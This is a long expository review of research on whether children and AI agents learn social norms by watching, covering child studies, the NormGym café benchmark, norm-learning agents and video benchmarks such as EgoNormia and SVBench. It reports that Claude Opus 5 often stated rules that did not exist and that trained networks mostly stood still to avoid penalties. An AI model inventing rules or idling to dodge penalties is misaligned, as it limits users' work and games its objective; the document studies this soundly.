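Older children can answer separate questions about what people do and what is acceptable. In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025) asked both kinds of question of 99 children aged nine to eleven from the Boston area. The children first answered questions about their own neighbourhood. Then they saw a slideshow of an invented "Neighborhood X", whose residents behaved either well or badly in 11 matched situations. For instance, a man cleaned up after his dog in one version and didn't in the other.

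Afterwards, the children estimated how many people in Neighborhood X would do each of five things. Those who had seen the bad version thought that about half the residents would do the bad things, such as littering, and that only a minority would do the good ones. Those who had seen the good version thought far better of the residents. The two groups also differed on three behaviors that the slides hadn't shown, such as keeping a parcel meant for another household. So the children had formed a general impression of how people behaved there and used it to predict new cases.

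The children also acted on this impression when each split 13 quarters with an unknown child from Neighborhood X. The median gift was six after the good slideshow and five after the bad one. The slideshow made no clear difference to how much they helped the experimenters in a later task, so its effect seems to have been limited to the neighbourhood. The children may have given less after the bad slideshow to punish the residents or because they regarded them as outsiders, so the smaller gifts don't necessarily reflect conformity.

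By contrast, the children's views of what is acceptable did not change. They thought littering was just as bad after seeing people litter. The study can't show whether watching conduct teaches injunctive norms as well as descriptive ones, because the researchers asked for the children's personal views about conduct in general, not what the residents of Neighborhood X approved of. A child might have thought that littering was wrong, that most people in Neighborhood X did it, and that they didn't mind. Deutchman and colleagues found that adults do infer how acceptable others find a behaviour when told how common it is.

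The children's views also had little room to change, because nearly all of them gave strongly disapproving answers about bad behaviour from the start. Their answers varied so little that the researchers reduced the five-point scale to two categories. Nine-year-olds have heard for years that littering is wrong, so 11 slides were unlikely to change their minds.

The slides also used words, since each photograph came with a sentence. Some of these sentences supplied information that the photographs left out. "The sign said to take one candy" states the local rule, and "This man walking by did not help her pick them up" points out an omission that a viewer might otherwise miss. Even "cut in line" implies a judgement, as "stole" does in the coat example. A version of the study without captions would show how much of the children's impression came from the pictures, but nobody seems to have run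 one.

Schroeder and colleagues summarize work by two other teams that tested filmed conduct more directly. Children aged four to eight watched videos of two or three people sharing generously, and then shared more themselves. Watching one person share generously several times did not have the same effect. This fits with the idea that children treat agreement between people as evidence of a norm, much as a viewer of the supermarket doors learns more from five shoppers than from one shopper on five days. It also suggests a simple test of whether a video model distinguishes between many people doing something once and one person doing it many times.

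### From children to machines

These findings give some reason to think a video model could learn norms without commentary. Infants may connect conformity with approval after watching wordless cartoons, and three-year-olds expect rules even when nobody states them. But children bring a great deal to these experiments that a video model lacks, and any part of it could explain the results.

Children learn what sanctions mean by receiving them. A baby who pulls her brother's hair loses her grip on it and gets a sharp look. Infants also seem to mind being excluded. *The Stress of Being Left Out* reports that eight-month-olds showed more distress and fewer signs of pleasure when two adults left them out of a ball game, and *Can You Feel My Pain?* found a similar emotional reaction at four months. The infants in Leipzig were therefore watching a kind of treatment they already disliked. For a model,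 a character turning away is at first just a change in the picture, and nothing happens to the model if it breaks a norm.

Jensen, Vaish and Schmidt (2014) argue in *The emergence of human prosociality* that people have a possibly innate emotional sensitivity to the needs of others. They cite research in which newborns cried on hearing another baby cry, but not on hearing equally loud sounds or recordings of their own crying. If this sensitivity is innate, a child has a reason to pay attention to distress before she has learned any norms. A developer would have to train a video model to pay similar attention, or hope that it learns to do so by predicting footage.

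The influence of language is harder to rule out than the word "preverbal" suggests. An eleven-month-old can't talk, but she has heard people talk every day of her life and probably understands a few common words, quite possibly including "no". Wordless animations like those used in Leipzig don't rule out the influence of that earlier exposure. Three-year-olds have also heard many remarks about the right way to do things. When they quickly conclude that a snail shell has a correct use, they may be generalizing from what adults have told them about spoons and shoes.

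An eleven-month-old baby has been awake for roughly 3,500 hours, which is less than half a per cent of the length of the video that Meta used to train V-JEPA 2. That video also shows many more households, streets and countries than any infant has seen. These advantages may or may not make up for the model's lack of a body, a family and a stake in the outcome. Researchers can start to find out by showing models the same four versions of a story that the infants saw.

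Children's failures to learn from video are also an imperfect guide to what a model can learn from it. Infants and toddlers generally learn less from a screen than from a live person, which psychologists call the video deficit. They may not realize that a film relates to the room they are in, or they may learn less because they can't interact with it. A model has no live experience to fall back on, but it doesn't have these difficulties with screens. A clip may therefore contain all the information a different learner would need, even if a toddler learns nothing from it.

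The clearest human comparison would be someone who grew up among people and faced their sanctions but had no access to their moral commentary. In 1892 the psychologist William James published the recollections of Theophilus d'Estrella, a deaf man who remembered thinking about right and wrong, including about stealing, before he learned any language. If his memory was accurate, a person can form moral ideas without hearing or reading any rules. But d'Estrella wrote his account as an adult, long after he had learned the words for what he described, and hindsight may have supplied some of the ideas. Before he learned language, he could also gesture to the people around him, and they could catch him stealing and punish him.

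## Whether artificial agents learn an unfamiliar norm by watching others

To test whether a learner can pick up a norm by watching, researchers need a rule it can't already know, like the one about the snail shell. This matters more for models than for children because models have read so much. A language model that waits its turn at a simulated post office may be recalling remarks about queueing from its training text. If customers may move only on even-numbered turns, the model can't rely on recall and has to learn the rule by watching the other customers.

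That rule is one of 50 in *NormGym*, the simulated community that Li and colleagues built to test this. Agents must be physically able to break the rules, because if a wall blocked a forbidden door, an agent would learn to avoid the door as it avoids any other wall and would comply perfectly without having learned a norm. In *NormGym*, an agent can walk out through the forbidden door. A red X then appears on the agent for one step, visible to everyone.

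### Two hundred steps in a café

The 50 norms fall into four families, which differ in what a newcomer has to keep track of.

| Family | Norms | Example | What decides whether a move is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Everyone must leave through the left door | Where the agent goes |
| Procedure | 11 | Nobody may move on three turns in a row | The agent's own recent moves, or the clock |
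| Coordination | 16 | The queue zigzags away from the counter | Where the others are and who came first |
| Allocation | 11 | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom, blue by the right | The agent's group, or who is already there |

At each step the simulation checks every agent's move against the hidden norm and sets ω = 1 for a breach and ω = 0 otherwise. The newcomer's reward for the step is

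R = R_task − λω

where R_task is the reward from its errand, including 10 points for each of two goals, and λ = 20. One breach therefore wipes out everything the newcomer can earn by finishing the errand. Every breach draws a sanction and nothing else does, which makes sanctions far more reliable here than in a metro station.

A trial runs as follows:

1. The newcomer enters a café that holds six to ten agents, itself included. The others follow the norm, apart from one that ignores it, so that there are breaches to see.
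2. For 200 steps the newcomer runs errands, such as reaching the counter and then leaving. At each step it receives a picture of the scene and a written list of everyone's positions. It chooses a move and writes down its best guess at the norm.
3. The researchers freeze the last guess and hand it back to the model for the tests.
4. The model does three test episodes in the café, with new starting positions and goals, and three in a layout it hasn't seen, such as a library or a pharmacy.

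In every test, the shortest route to the two goals breaks the norm, so an agent can't comply by luck. It could comply by not moving, however, so Li and colleagues report joint success, the share of episodes in which the agent reaches both goals without ever breaking the norm.

| Who took the test | Joint success, café | Joint success, new layouts | Task success, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
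| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B, the best of four small open models | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human performance on each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100.0% |
| A route planner that ignores the norm | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The large models could run the errands, and GPT-5.6 Sol could nearly always follow a norm once it had read it, but the models had trouble finding out what the norm was. What they did learn mostly carried over to new rooms, so they hadn't just memorized safe squares in the café.

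The human figure is not a fair benchmark because a typical person would presumably score lower, though these numbers don't show by how much. Fifty people each tried two of 25 norms, and Li and colleagues kept the best performance on each norm because they only wanted to show that the tasks were solvable.

### Learning from one's own breaches

Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol score each written guess from 1 to 7 for how well it matched the true norm, and human raters agreed with about 70% of a sample of these scores. The guesses improved most after the newcomer's own breaches, less after it saw others break the norm, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. A model that learns only from video can't break the norm itself, so it has to rely on the two kinds of evidence that improved the guesses least.

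In one trial, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. It kept this belief from step 40 to step 96, while the other agents made 173 such moves without getting a red X. It revised the belief only when one of its own moves drew a sanction.

Every real breach gets a mark here, so a single unmarked move should have been enough to refute the belief, whereas silence after a breach meant little in the supermarket. Even if only one breach in ten were marked, the chance of 173 unmarked breaches in a row would be about one in 80 million.

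Even an ideal reasoner would show some of the general pattern. One compliant move is weak evidence, so under Bayes' rule each should change the reasoner's beliefs only slightly. But these small changes should add up, and over 56 steps in the café they didn't. A newcomer's own breach is also unusually informative, because the newcomer was probably acting on its current guess and now knows that the guess was wrong or incomplete, whereas somebody else's breach may be consistent with that guess.

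The test also presented the two kinds of breach differently. In the prompts that Li and colleagues published, the model reads in text that it has just been sanctioned, and its memory records such steps. Another agent's sanction appears only as a red X in the picture. The memory lists where the other agents stood but not which of them were marked, so the model lost that information by the next step unless it had mentioned the X in its own reasoning. Part of the gap between own and others' breaches may therefore reflect a failure to see the X or the lack of a record of it. A version that reported everyone's sanctions in the same words would settle this.

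People seem to approach the task differently. Most participants said they relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own breaches of the norm.

More time in the café didn't help the models much either. The stronger ones improved their guesses quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although they kept breaking the norm and being sanctioned for it. Their final guesses also included many rules that didn't exist. Claude Opus 5 often listed four or more rules for a community that had one, and 43% of the rules it stated were invented. In one trial it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added a compulsory exit route and several forbidden areas.

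### Imitation, and an attempt at training

An agent could pass some of these tests by copying whatever the others do. To check, Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the other agents a harmless extra habit, such as pausing after every move or always using the same exit. Nobody was sanctioned for not sharing the habit. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight.

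The model did worse on the two norms that forbid using a particular door. In one of these, it interpreted the pauses as queueing and giving way, and missed the rule about the door. Even so, it copied less than the newcomers in the text-only community that Wynn and colleagues studied. But the model had already mastered the eight norms, and agents are most likely to imitate when they don't know the rule.

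Li and colleagues also tried to train the missing skill. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model, on 33 of the norms and kept 17 for testing. The best method trained the model both to choose a permitted move for itself and to judge, from an episode's history, including the sanctions, whether another agent's next move would break the norm. Joint success on the 17 new norms rose from 0.0% to 13.7% (7 of 51 episodes). Part of this small gain may come from an earlier round of training on recordings of successful episodes. After training, the model still barely revised its guesses when it saw what happened to others.

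Practising the judging exercise alone raised accuracy on new norms from 53.4%, close to guessing, to 79.9%, but joint success stayed at zero. Judging someone else's move from a record of past conduct and sanctions is close to what one would ask of a model trained on video. A small model can apparently get better at this, at least for new variants of rules it has practised on, but that didn't enable it to learn a norm while carrying out its own task.

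### What the café leaves out

None of this tests video pretraining. The large models had all learned from text, which didn't contain the hidden norms but had taught them what queues, doors and rules are. The prompt also explained that a norm might apply and that a red X meant somebody had broken it, and it instructed the models to work out the norm. A viewer of real footage has to discover all of this without being told. The models also read everyone's coordinates in words, so the test is weak evidence of whether they could have followed the scene from images.

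The models' weights stayed fixed throughout the 200 steps, so the models could learn only by reasoning about recent events and keeping notes. Video pretraining, by contrast, adjusts a model's weights over millions of clips. A model could be bad at the first kind of learning but good at the second. The result is therefore more a warning about agents expected to pick up local customs on the job than a prediction about what video pretraining would teach.

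*NormGym* also included learners that had not been trained on text. Li and colleagues trained small neural networks from scratch by trial and error, one for each norm, over a million steps. The better design reached joint success of 12.7% in the café and 2.0% elsewhere. In the café tests, it spent more than half of its steps waiting, which can avoid a 20-point penalty, and in a fifth of the episodes it only waited. When the researchers removed the penalties for breaches and collisions, the same design reached its goals almost every time but ignored the norm. These networks also had to learn how to find a door, and they worked from a coded map rather than pictures, so their failure doesn't prove that a learner needs text.

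### Agents designed to learn norms

Agents designed specifically to acquire norms from a group do better at it than general-purpose language models, but only because their designers built in part of what they needed to learn. Examples are the newcomer in Oldenburg and Tan's apple orchards and the agents in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022; not the Köster who studied infants) and *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021).

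| Study | What the researchers built in | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| Oldenburg and Tan | A list of 68 possible norms, the assumption that everyone shares the same ones, a planner, a cost for breaking them | Which norms on the list were in force |
| Köster and colleagues | Which berries were taboo | To avoid those berries and to punish agents that ate them |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | Which events count as sanctions, a shared record of them, a motive to punish what the group punishes | What the group punishes, when to punish, how to avoid punishment |

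Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer is the clearest counterexample to the pattern in *NormGym*, because it learned most of the active norms within 300 steps without seeing any sanctions. An agent can therefore learn norms by watching others comply, provided it knows what to look for. The newcomer only had to choose from its list of possible norms, whereas the language models in the café had to come up with the rule without a list.

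The newcomer was most prone to infer false norms when there were few real ones. With only one norm in force, 6% of the norms it was confident about were real, compared with about a third when there were five.

Some norms were also much easier to learn by watching than others. In a further experiment, Oldenburg and Tan let agents die and replaced them with novices who had to learn from the survivors. A ban on taking too many apples persisted even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the duty of cleaners to clean the river died out even when they lived for 600. Everyone followed the ban, so a novice could learn it from five others, while a novice cleaner had only one other cleaner to watch. The agents also reconsidered which norms to follow every ten steps, which may have made the problem worse because they often abandoned a cleaning job halfway. Video probably has a similar bias, since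 it shows many people keeping off flower beds but few performing the duties of a lifeguard or an usher.

Three novice agents that started with no norms watched one another and tried out rules. Each took the others' experiments as evidence of norms, so they ended up sharing a set that often served no purpose. This could become a practical problem if robots learn norms from footage that includes other robots.

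In a study not designed to test learning by watching, Köster and colleagues had agents forage in a world with a poisonous berry whose delayed effects made it hard to connect the berry with the harm. The agents learned to avoid the berry better when eating it was taboo, because other agents punished it immediately. A second taboo, on a harmless berry, improved the group's results further. In an article about the study, Köster and colleagues explain that enforcing a norm is a skill, and that the pointless taboo gave the agents more practice at it. An earlier version of the paper, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), reported the better outcomes for the middle stages of learning.

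These agents started from raw pixels and had read nothing, so an agent can learn to comply with an arbitrary rule without words. But they learned from what happened to them when they ate the berry, which is the kind of evidence that helped most in *NormGym* and that video can't supply. The finding about practice may still be useful to someone training on video. People often frown at each other over trivial rules about elbows and hats, and a model might learn from those cases what a frown means before it sees a rarer and more serious breach, though none of these studies tested that.

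The agents trained by Vinitsky and colleagues come closest to learning norms from pictures of other agents' sanctions. In one of their two games, 16 agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Berries grow faster when more of them are the same colour, so every agent gains if the group settles on one, but half the agents prefer red and half prefer green. Any agent can zap another with a beam that freezes it for a while, and an agent zapped again soon afterwards loses 10 points.

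Whenever one agent has another within range, the simulation saves the picture c that the first agent saw, along with a label z, which is 1 if it then fired and 0 if it didn't. All the agents receive all of these records. Each trains a private classifier Ψ, a small network that looks at a picture and estimates the probability that the group would punish, by reducing the error

L = −(1/M) Σ [z log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c))]

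over M records. The error is large when the classifier confidently predicts the wrong response. An agent then earns a bonus for zapping when its classifier says that the group would, and pays a penalty twice as large for zapping when it says that the group wouldn't.

Agents rarely zap when they could, so Vinitsky and colleagues sampled 32 zaps and 1,024 non-zaps at a time and gave the two groups equal weight. A developer could do the same for the rare objections in the made-up post office, but someone would first have to find and label them.

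The classifiers soon became accurate and helped the groups do better. On average, more than half the berries ended up one colour, and the agents' total reward rose even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. In some groups, a few early accidents became the custom, and the group settled on blue even though no agent preferred it.

When each agent could learn only from the sanctions it had observed itself, the group did worse than with the shared record but better than agents with no classifier. So these agents benefited from seeing others sanctioned, while the language models in the café benefited little from it. One likely reason is that the record described everyone's sanctions in the same form. This fits the suspicion that the prompts in *NormGym* put the models at a disadvantage.

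The labels counted every zap as disapproval, but agents also zapped each other to get to a berry first. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the early "norm" in some groups was to zap anyone who might compete for a visible berry. A classifier trained on these labels can predict who will get zapped, but it can't distinguish disapproval from an attack over a berry, and real footage would make this problem worse.

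When the classifiers kept learning throughout, the group's gains appeared early and then faded, so the researchers froze the classifiers partway through. They couldn't establish why the gains faded. Once the agents had stopped doing the forbidden thing, there were no new examples of anyone punishing it, and the classifiers may have stopped recognising it as forbidden. If so, the sceptics' point about well-kept norms would apply to retaining a norm as well as to learning it.

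These classifiers needed only a single picture because each agent's colour showed what it had been doing. An agent turned the colour of the last berry it had planted, and grey when it had been eating. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to a child who has stolen a cookie and still has chocolate on his face. People who push into a queue look like everyone else a second later, so a classifier would have to see what happened beforehand. The researchers suggest replacing the single picture with a short video of the moments before each sanction, which might let agents learn norms whose violation leaves no visible mark on the offender.

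## Testing whether a model's knowledge of norms comes from video

A developer shows a vision-language model a clip of a man in a gym who finds a bench with a towel lying across it and nobody nearby, and asks what the man should do. The model answers that he should check whether someone is using the bench before he sits down. The answer is sensible, but it is little evidence that the model learned the norm from video. The model may have learned what the towel means from footage of people leaving towels on benches and coming back to them, or it may have read a gym's rules. If the question mentioned the towel, the model could have answered without the clip.

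As in the coat example, the model needs both a fact about the scene and a norm, which in this case is that a towel means somebody is using the bench. It is fairly easy to test whether the model got the fact from the clip, but much harder to test whether it learned the norm from video.

### A procedure in five steps

1. Choose the norms. Take some that show well on camera, such as personal distance, and some that don't, such as ownership. Add an invented one, as in *NormGym*, and have actors follow it on film. For each norm, film a breach, a case of compliance and a harmless oddity.
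2. Vary the input. Ask the same questions with no clip (a blind test), with a written description of the clip, and with the clip itself, first silent and then with sound.
3. Control for the language backbone by comparing models that share one but trained on different footage.
4. Measure surprise, meaning how badly the model predicts what happens next. This works even for a model that can't understand a question.
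5. Observe conduct. Give the agent a job that it could finish faster by breaking the norm.

The third step is necessary because a model that scores 20% without the clip and 60% with it may have used the clip only to detect the towel. To test where knowledge of the norm came from, a developer could train two copies of one language backbone on gym footage. The first copy's footage would include people reserving benches with towels and objecting when others took those benches. The second copy's footage would show other scenes from the same gyms. If both copies correctly interpret the towel, the knowledge probably came from the backbone, but if only the first does, it came from the footage. The difference should be clearest for an invented norm, such as a ban on using the benches by the mirror in striped socks, because the backbone can't supply the answer.

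### With and without the clip

Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared the three kinds of input in *EgoNormia*, using 1,853 questions about 1,077 clips from Ego4D, a collection of footage from people wearing cameras. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, and the model has to decide what the camera wearer should do next. It picks one of five actions and then one of five justifications. In a separate task, it identifies every acceptable action. The norms concern safety, privacy, personal distance, politeness, cooperation, coordination and clear communication, and the questions favour situations in which these conflict. For instance, rushing over to help the hiker could leave both people stuck.

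The table shows how often a model chose both the right action and the right justification. A dash marks a combination outside the main results.

| Who answered | Question only | With a written description | With the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.1% | – | 53.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2% | 30.7% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 12.2% | 14.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
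| o3-mini | 15.0% | 41.5% | – |
| People | – | – | 92.4% |

The best model scored almost 39 points below people. The models also did much better with the clip than without it, partly because the researchers had removed questions that language models could answer without seeing the clip.

Suppose a model answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly without the clips. With the clips, it answers 380 of those 400 correctly and 300 of the other 600. Its score over all 1,000 questions rises from 40% to 68%, a gain of 28 points. If the researchers remove the 400 questions, its score on the remaining 600 rises from 0% to 50%, so the gain appears to be 50 points.

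This filter probably explains why every blind score in the table is below 25.3%, the score a program could get by always choosing the same option. The filter makes sense for a test of whether models use what they see. But the low blind scores don't show that models know few norms from text, because the filter removed many of the questions for which text was enough.

The clips had no sound, so the input included no spoken commentary. The models received only one frame per second, with all the frames laid out in a single image. At that rate, a glare that lasts half a second has an even chance of falling between two frames.

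Gemini 1.5 Flash, which wrote the descriptions for the middle column, scored 41.7% from the clips but only 14.7% from its own descriptions. The descriptions must still have contained a good deal of the necessary information, because o3-mini scored 41.5% from them without seeing any clips. These results don't establish Rezaei and colleagues' conclusion that language has a fundamental limitation in capturing things like spatial relations and visible emotion, because better descriptions might have closed the gap.

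The results also don't show that any model learned a norm from video, because all the models in the table had trained on text. A model can detect from a clip that the hiker is stuck and draw on its language backbone for the idea that one ought to help him.

Rezaei and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning on 100 questions to see where it went wrong. More than 70% of the mistakes were about norms, such as misjudging what would be sensible or giving priority to the wrong norm. Fewer than 25% were about what the clip showed. In more capable models, a larger share of the mistakes concerned which norm should take priority.

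This seems to conflict with the trials by Zhao and colleagues, in which describing the relevant objects helped a model far more than supplying norms did. The format may explain the difference, because five written options give a model clues about what to look for, while an agent that plans its own actions has to notice the towel unprompted. The method may also undercount perception failures. If a model misses a companion's raised hand, its answer won't include it, and a reader could mistake the oversight for poor judgement about norms.

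When the researchers retrieved the five most similar cases from the rest of *EgoNormia* for each new clip and added them to GPT-4o's prompt, its score rose from 39.8% to 49.2%. Adding randomly chosen cases raised it to 41.3%. With the similar cases, GPT-4o became slightly worse at identifying every acceptable action, falling from 59.6 to 56.2 out of 100. On 11 questions about footage from robot assistants, it got five right with retrieval and at most two without it, while people got eight. Since the retrieved cases supply norms in words, the improvement doesn't show that the model learned anything from the footage.

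These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may score considerably higher. But the newer models that Zhao and colleagues tested in 2026 still followed unstated norms in only about a quarter of trials.

### Whether the model can read the scene

A model can't learn personal distance from footage if it can't tell how far apart people are or which way they are facing. Garcia, McMahon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans*, tested more than 350 image, video and language models on this kind of perception. According to Popular Science's *AI still can't beat humans at reading social cues*, volunteers watched three-second clips of two people and rated them from 1 to 5 on questions such as whether the two were facing each other and whether the interaction seemed positive. The volunteers largely agreed with one another, but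 the models predicted their ratings poorly.

Language models generally did better than image and video models, but they worked from captions written by people who had already interpreted the scene. Most of the models were openly available and some were several years old, so the result is weak evidence about the best current systems. It applies better to the kind of vision model a developer might use as a starting point.

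According to *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (2025), the results are probably poor because people judge such scenes partly from how bodies are positioned in three dimensions, which most vision models don't capture. An evaluator should therefore begin with questions about the scene alone, such as who is looking at whom or who stepped back first. If a model can't answer these, its mistakes about the norm are hard to interpret.

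*VideoNorms* suggests that vision-language models also have trouble identifying the gestures that matter. The researchers gave seven open models a clip, its transcript and a stated norm, and asked whether the characters followed or broke the norm. They scored the answers with F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the breaches and most of the breaches it reports are real. They calculated a second F1 for compliance. The best average of the two scores was 70.4 out of 100 for the American clips and 63.0 for the Chinese ones.

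Nearly all the models did worse on breaches than on compliance, partly because breaches were less common. Characters kept the norm in about four-fifths of the Chinese cases, so a program that always answered "kept" would score about 89 on compliance and 0 on breaches. One model, LLaVA-Next-Video, scored 89.2 and 7.0, so it may have done little more than answer "kept" every time. A coin toss would score about 62 and 29. In the American clips, where breaches were more common, two of the seven models did better on breaches than on compliance.

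The models also had to cite evidence for their answers, and GPT-5 graded that evidence from 1 to 5. Every model scored lower on non-verbal evidence, such as a gesture or expression, than on what the characters said. InternVL3.5, for example, averaged 2.64 for verbal and 2.22 for non-verbal evidence in the American clips. When the models had to state the norm themselves, none averaged more than 2.70 in either culture. Because they all had the transcript, these scores may overestimate how well they would do with wordless video. Running the same clips without the transcript would be an easy test of this.

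Researchers can also ask a model to generate a scene and see how the people in it behave. In *SVBench*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave eight video generators 135 prompts based on 15 psychology experiments. Each prompt described a situation but not its outcome. In one, a woman keeps reaching for a pen under a table while a boy watches, and the test is whether the boy in the generated video helps her.

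Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each clip on five yes-or-no questions: whether it showed the intended behaviour, followed the prompt, made social sense, included cues such as gaze, and looked plausible as video. The score is the share of yes answers.

| Generator | All 15 tasks | Queueing | Personal space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 Pro | 79.6% | 82.5% | 65.0% |
| Veo 3.1 | 72.4% | 75.6% | 45.0% |
| Hailuo 02 | 56.4% | 55.6% | 47.5% |
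| Kling 2.5 Turbo | 52.2% | 40.0% | 47.5% |
| Wan 2.2 | 48.3% | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| LongCat-Video | 39.2% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| HunyuanVideo | 30.8% | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| LTX | 27.6% | 20.0% | 35.0% |

Seven of the eight generators did worse on personal space than overall, even though footage shows people keeping their distance all the time. The individual scores are rough because each task had only nine prompts. They may also be too high, since a clip could score 20% just for looking plausible. Ten people who rated a sample of 160 clips ranked the generators much as Gemini did, but were stricter about whether the behaviour was right.

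The better generators may well have learned how people queue from footage, but they take written prompts and train on captioned video, so text could have contributed. A generated queue also shows only that the model can reproduce usual conduct. Peng and colleagues left the experiment closest to the question of norms, on how people respond to a violation, out of the 15 because they judged that it needed longer clips than current generators can make.

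### The same dilemma in words and in a picture

Some evidence seems to show that pictures make a model's moral judgement worse. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, gave six vision-language models the same dilemmas in three forms:

- Text: a short written description.
- Caption: the model first describes a picture of the dilemma and copies out the words in it, then decides from what it has written.
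- Image: the model decides directly from the picture, a still in the style of a video game with the text of the dilemma drawn into it.

In one experiment, the researchers varied how many lives would be saved and lost if the model acted. When LLaMA-3.2-90B was given the dilemma as text, its probability of acting rose from about 0.1, when ten lives would be lost for each one saved, to about 0.6, when ten would be saved for each one lost. With the image, the probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 regardless of the numbers. LLaVA-v1.6-34B rarely acted when given the text but nearly always acted when given the image. Captions generally gave results close to those for text, so the extra detail in the scene doesn't explain the change.

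Images also made most of the models more willing to act when the decision-maker stood to benefit. They nearly eliminated preferences between groups, such as saving the young before the old. Yang and colleagues count this as a loss of values. That is reasonable when a model stops preferring humans to animals, but it is less clear that a model gets worse when it stops favouring the poor over the rich.

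The models copied the text in the pictures almost perfectly when asked, so illegible words are an unlikely explanation. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers may have done most of their safety training on text, so that it has less influence on how a model responds to images. They also suggest that striking visual details may push a model to describe what it sees instead of working out what to do. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more consistent than the others in weighing lives, and the larger of two Qwen models was more consistent than the smaller one, so the problem may be fixable.

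This result doesn't show that video teaches norms poorly. Each model had the same weights in all three conditions, and its answers to the text show that it had already learned to weigh lives, but it failed to use that knowledge when given the image. The pictures were also stills of unusual emergencies that showed no one reacting to anyone's actions, and none of the models learned anything from them during the test.

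However, the result should concern developers who plan to rely on norms learned from text, because a robot could pass every written test of its values and still fail to apply those values to what its camera records.

### Surprise in a model without language

A model that has learned no language can't answer questions, but a researcher can measure how badly it predicts what happens next. Developmental psychologists similarly show infants an impossible event and time how long the infants look at it. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied the idea to V-JEPA, a model trained on video without text and the predecessor of V-JEPA 2.

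They showed the model pairs of videos that were identical except for one impossible event. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen in both, but in one of them it never comes out. They measured surprise as follows:

1. An encoder f turns the frames so far into an abstract summary.
2. A predictor p uses this to predict the summary of the next few frames.
3. A second encoder g summarizes the frames that actually follow.
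4. The distance between the prediction and the actual summary is the surprise at time t:

S_t = ‖p(f(past frames)) − g(next frames)‖₁

The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of numbers. The researchers averaged S_t over each video and counted the model as correct if the impossible video had the higher average. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

V-JEPA was right for 98% of the pairs in a test called IntPhys, 66% in a second test and 62% in a third. Untrained copies of the network, a model that predicted pixels, and two vision-language models asked which video was impossible all scored close to chance. A V-JEPA model trained on only 128 hours of unique video scored over 70% on IntPhys.

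The kind of footage mattered more than the amount. Training on tutorials produced the best results, while training on short clips of hand movements left the model near chance. V-JEPA also did badly on collisions, and Garrido and colleagues suggest that objects may not interact often enough in its training data. If so, glares may also be too rare for a model to learn from.

Video models did much worse on IntPhys2, a harder test with more realistic lighting and sometimes a moving camera. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) tested four models, including V-JEPA 2 and a V-JEPA they had trained on 472 hours of footage from cameras worn by three small children. All four scored between 50% and 54%, compared with 96.44% for people. The models' surprise rose and fell in much the same way in the possible and impossible videos, so small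 amounts of noise could decide which video had the higher average. The method can therefore fail even on basic physics, and a null result for norms would be hard to interpret unless the same model had first passed a simpler test.

### Two actions and two reactions

Measuring a model's surprise at a breach isn't enough to test whether it has learned a norm, because a model that predicts footage well should also assign a low probability to a harmless oddity, such as a man doing a handstand on a gym bench. A breach differs from an oddity in how people react to it.

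Researchers could adapt Köster and Hepach's infant experiment to measure this. They could film actors performing its four versions, in which two people either welcome or exclude a newcomer who has conformed or deviated, and measure the model's surprise during the reaction. The surprise values in this table are invented.

| Version | If the model links conduct to reaction | If it responds only to novelty |
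|---|---|---|
| Conforms, others approve | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Conforms, others exclude | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Deviates, others approve | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Deviates, others exclude | 1.1 | 1.6 |

As with the infants' pupils, what matters is the interaction, or surprise at the mismatches minus surprise at the matches. For the first model it is

(1.4 + 1.5) − (1.0 + 1.1) = 0.8

For the second it is

(1.3 + 1.3) − (1.0 + 1.6) = 0

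The second model's surprise is 0.3 higher for deviation and 0.3 higher for exclusion, but the model doesn't connect the two. Judged only by the last row, it would seem to know more about norms than the first model, because its surprise there is higher.

With an arbitrary action, like knocking two balls together, the experiment tests whether the model expects any group to approve of conformity. To find out whether training footage taught the model a particular norm, the researchers could instead leave out the first two characters and use a familiar situation. For example, a woman finishes with a gym bench and either wipes it down or leaves it wet, and the man waiting for it either smiles or scowls. If the interaction is positive here, the model learned the link between wiping and smiling in training.

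The gym version also suits V-JEPA better because the model processes only three or four seconds of video at a time. In the version with three characters, the group's conduct would fall outside that window by the time the group reacted. The researchers could use this limit as a check by showing the model only the newcomer's action and the reaction, with no sign of what the group did. The interaction should then disappear. If it doesn't, something else in the clips is producing it.

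Several other precautions would help:

- In half the stories, swap which action the group performs, so that a model can't get a positive interaction from the look of one action.
- Run untrained copies of the network, which should give an interaction near zero.
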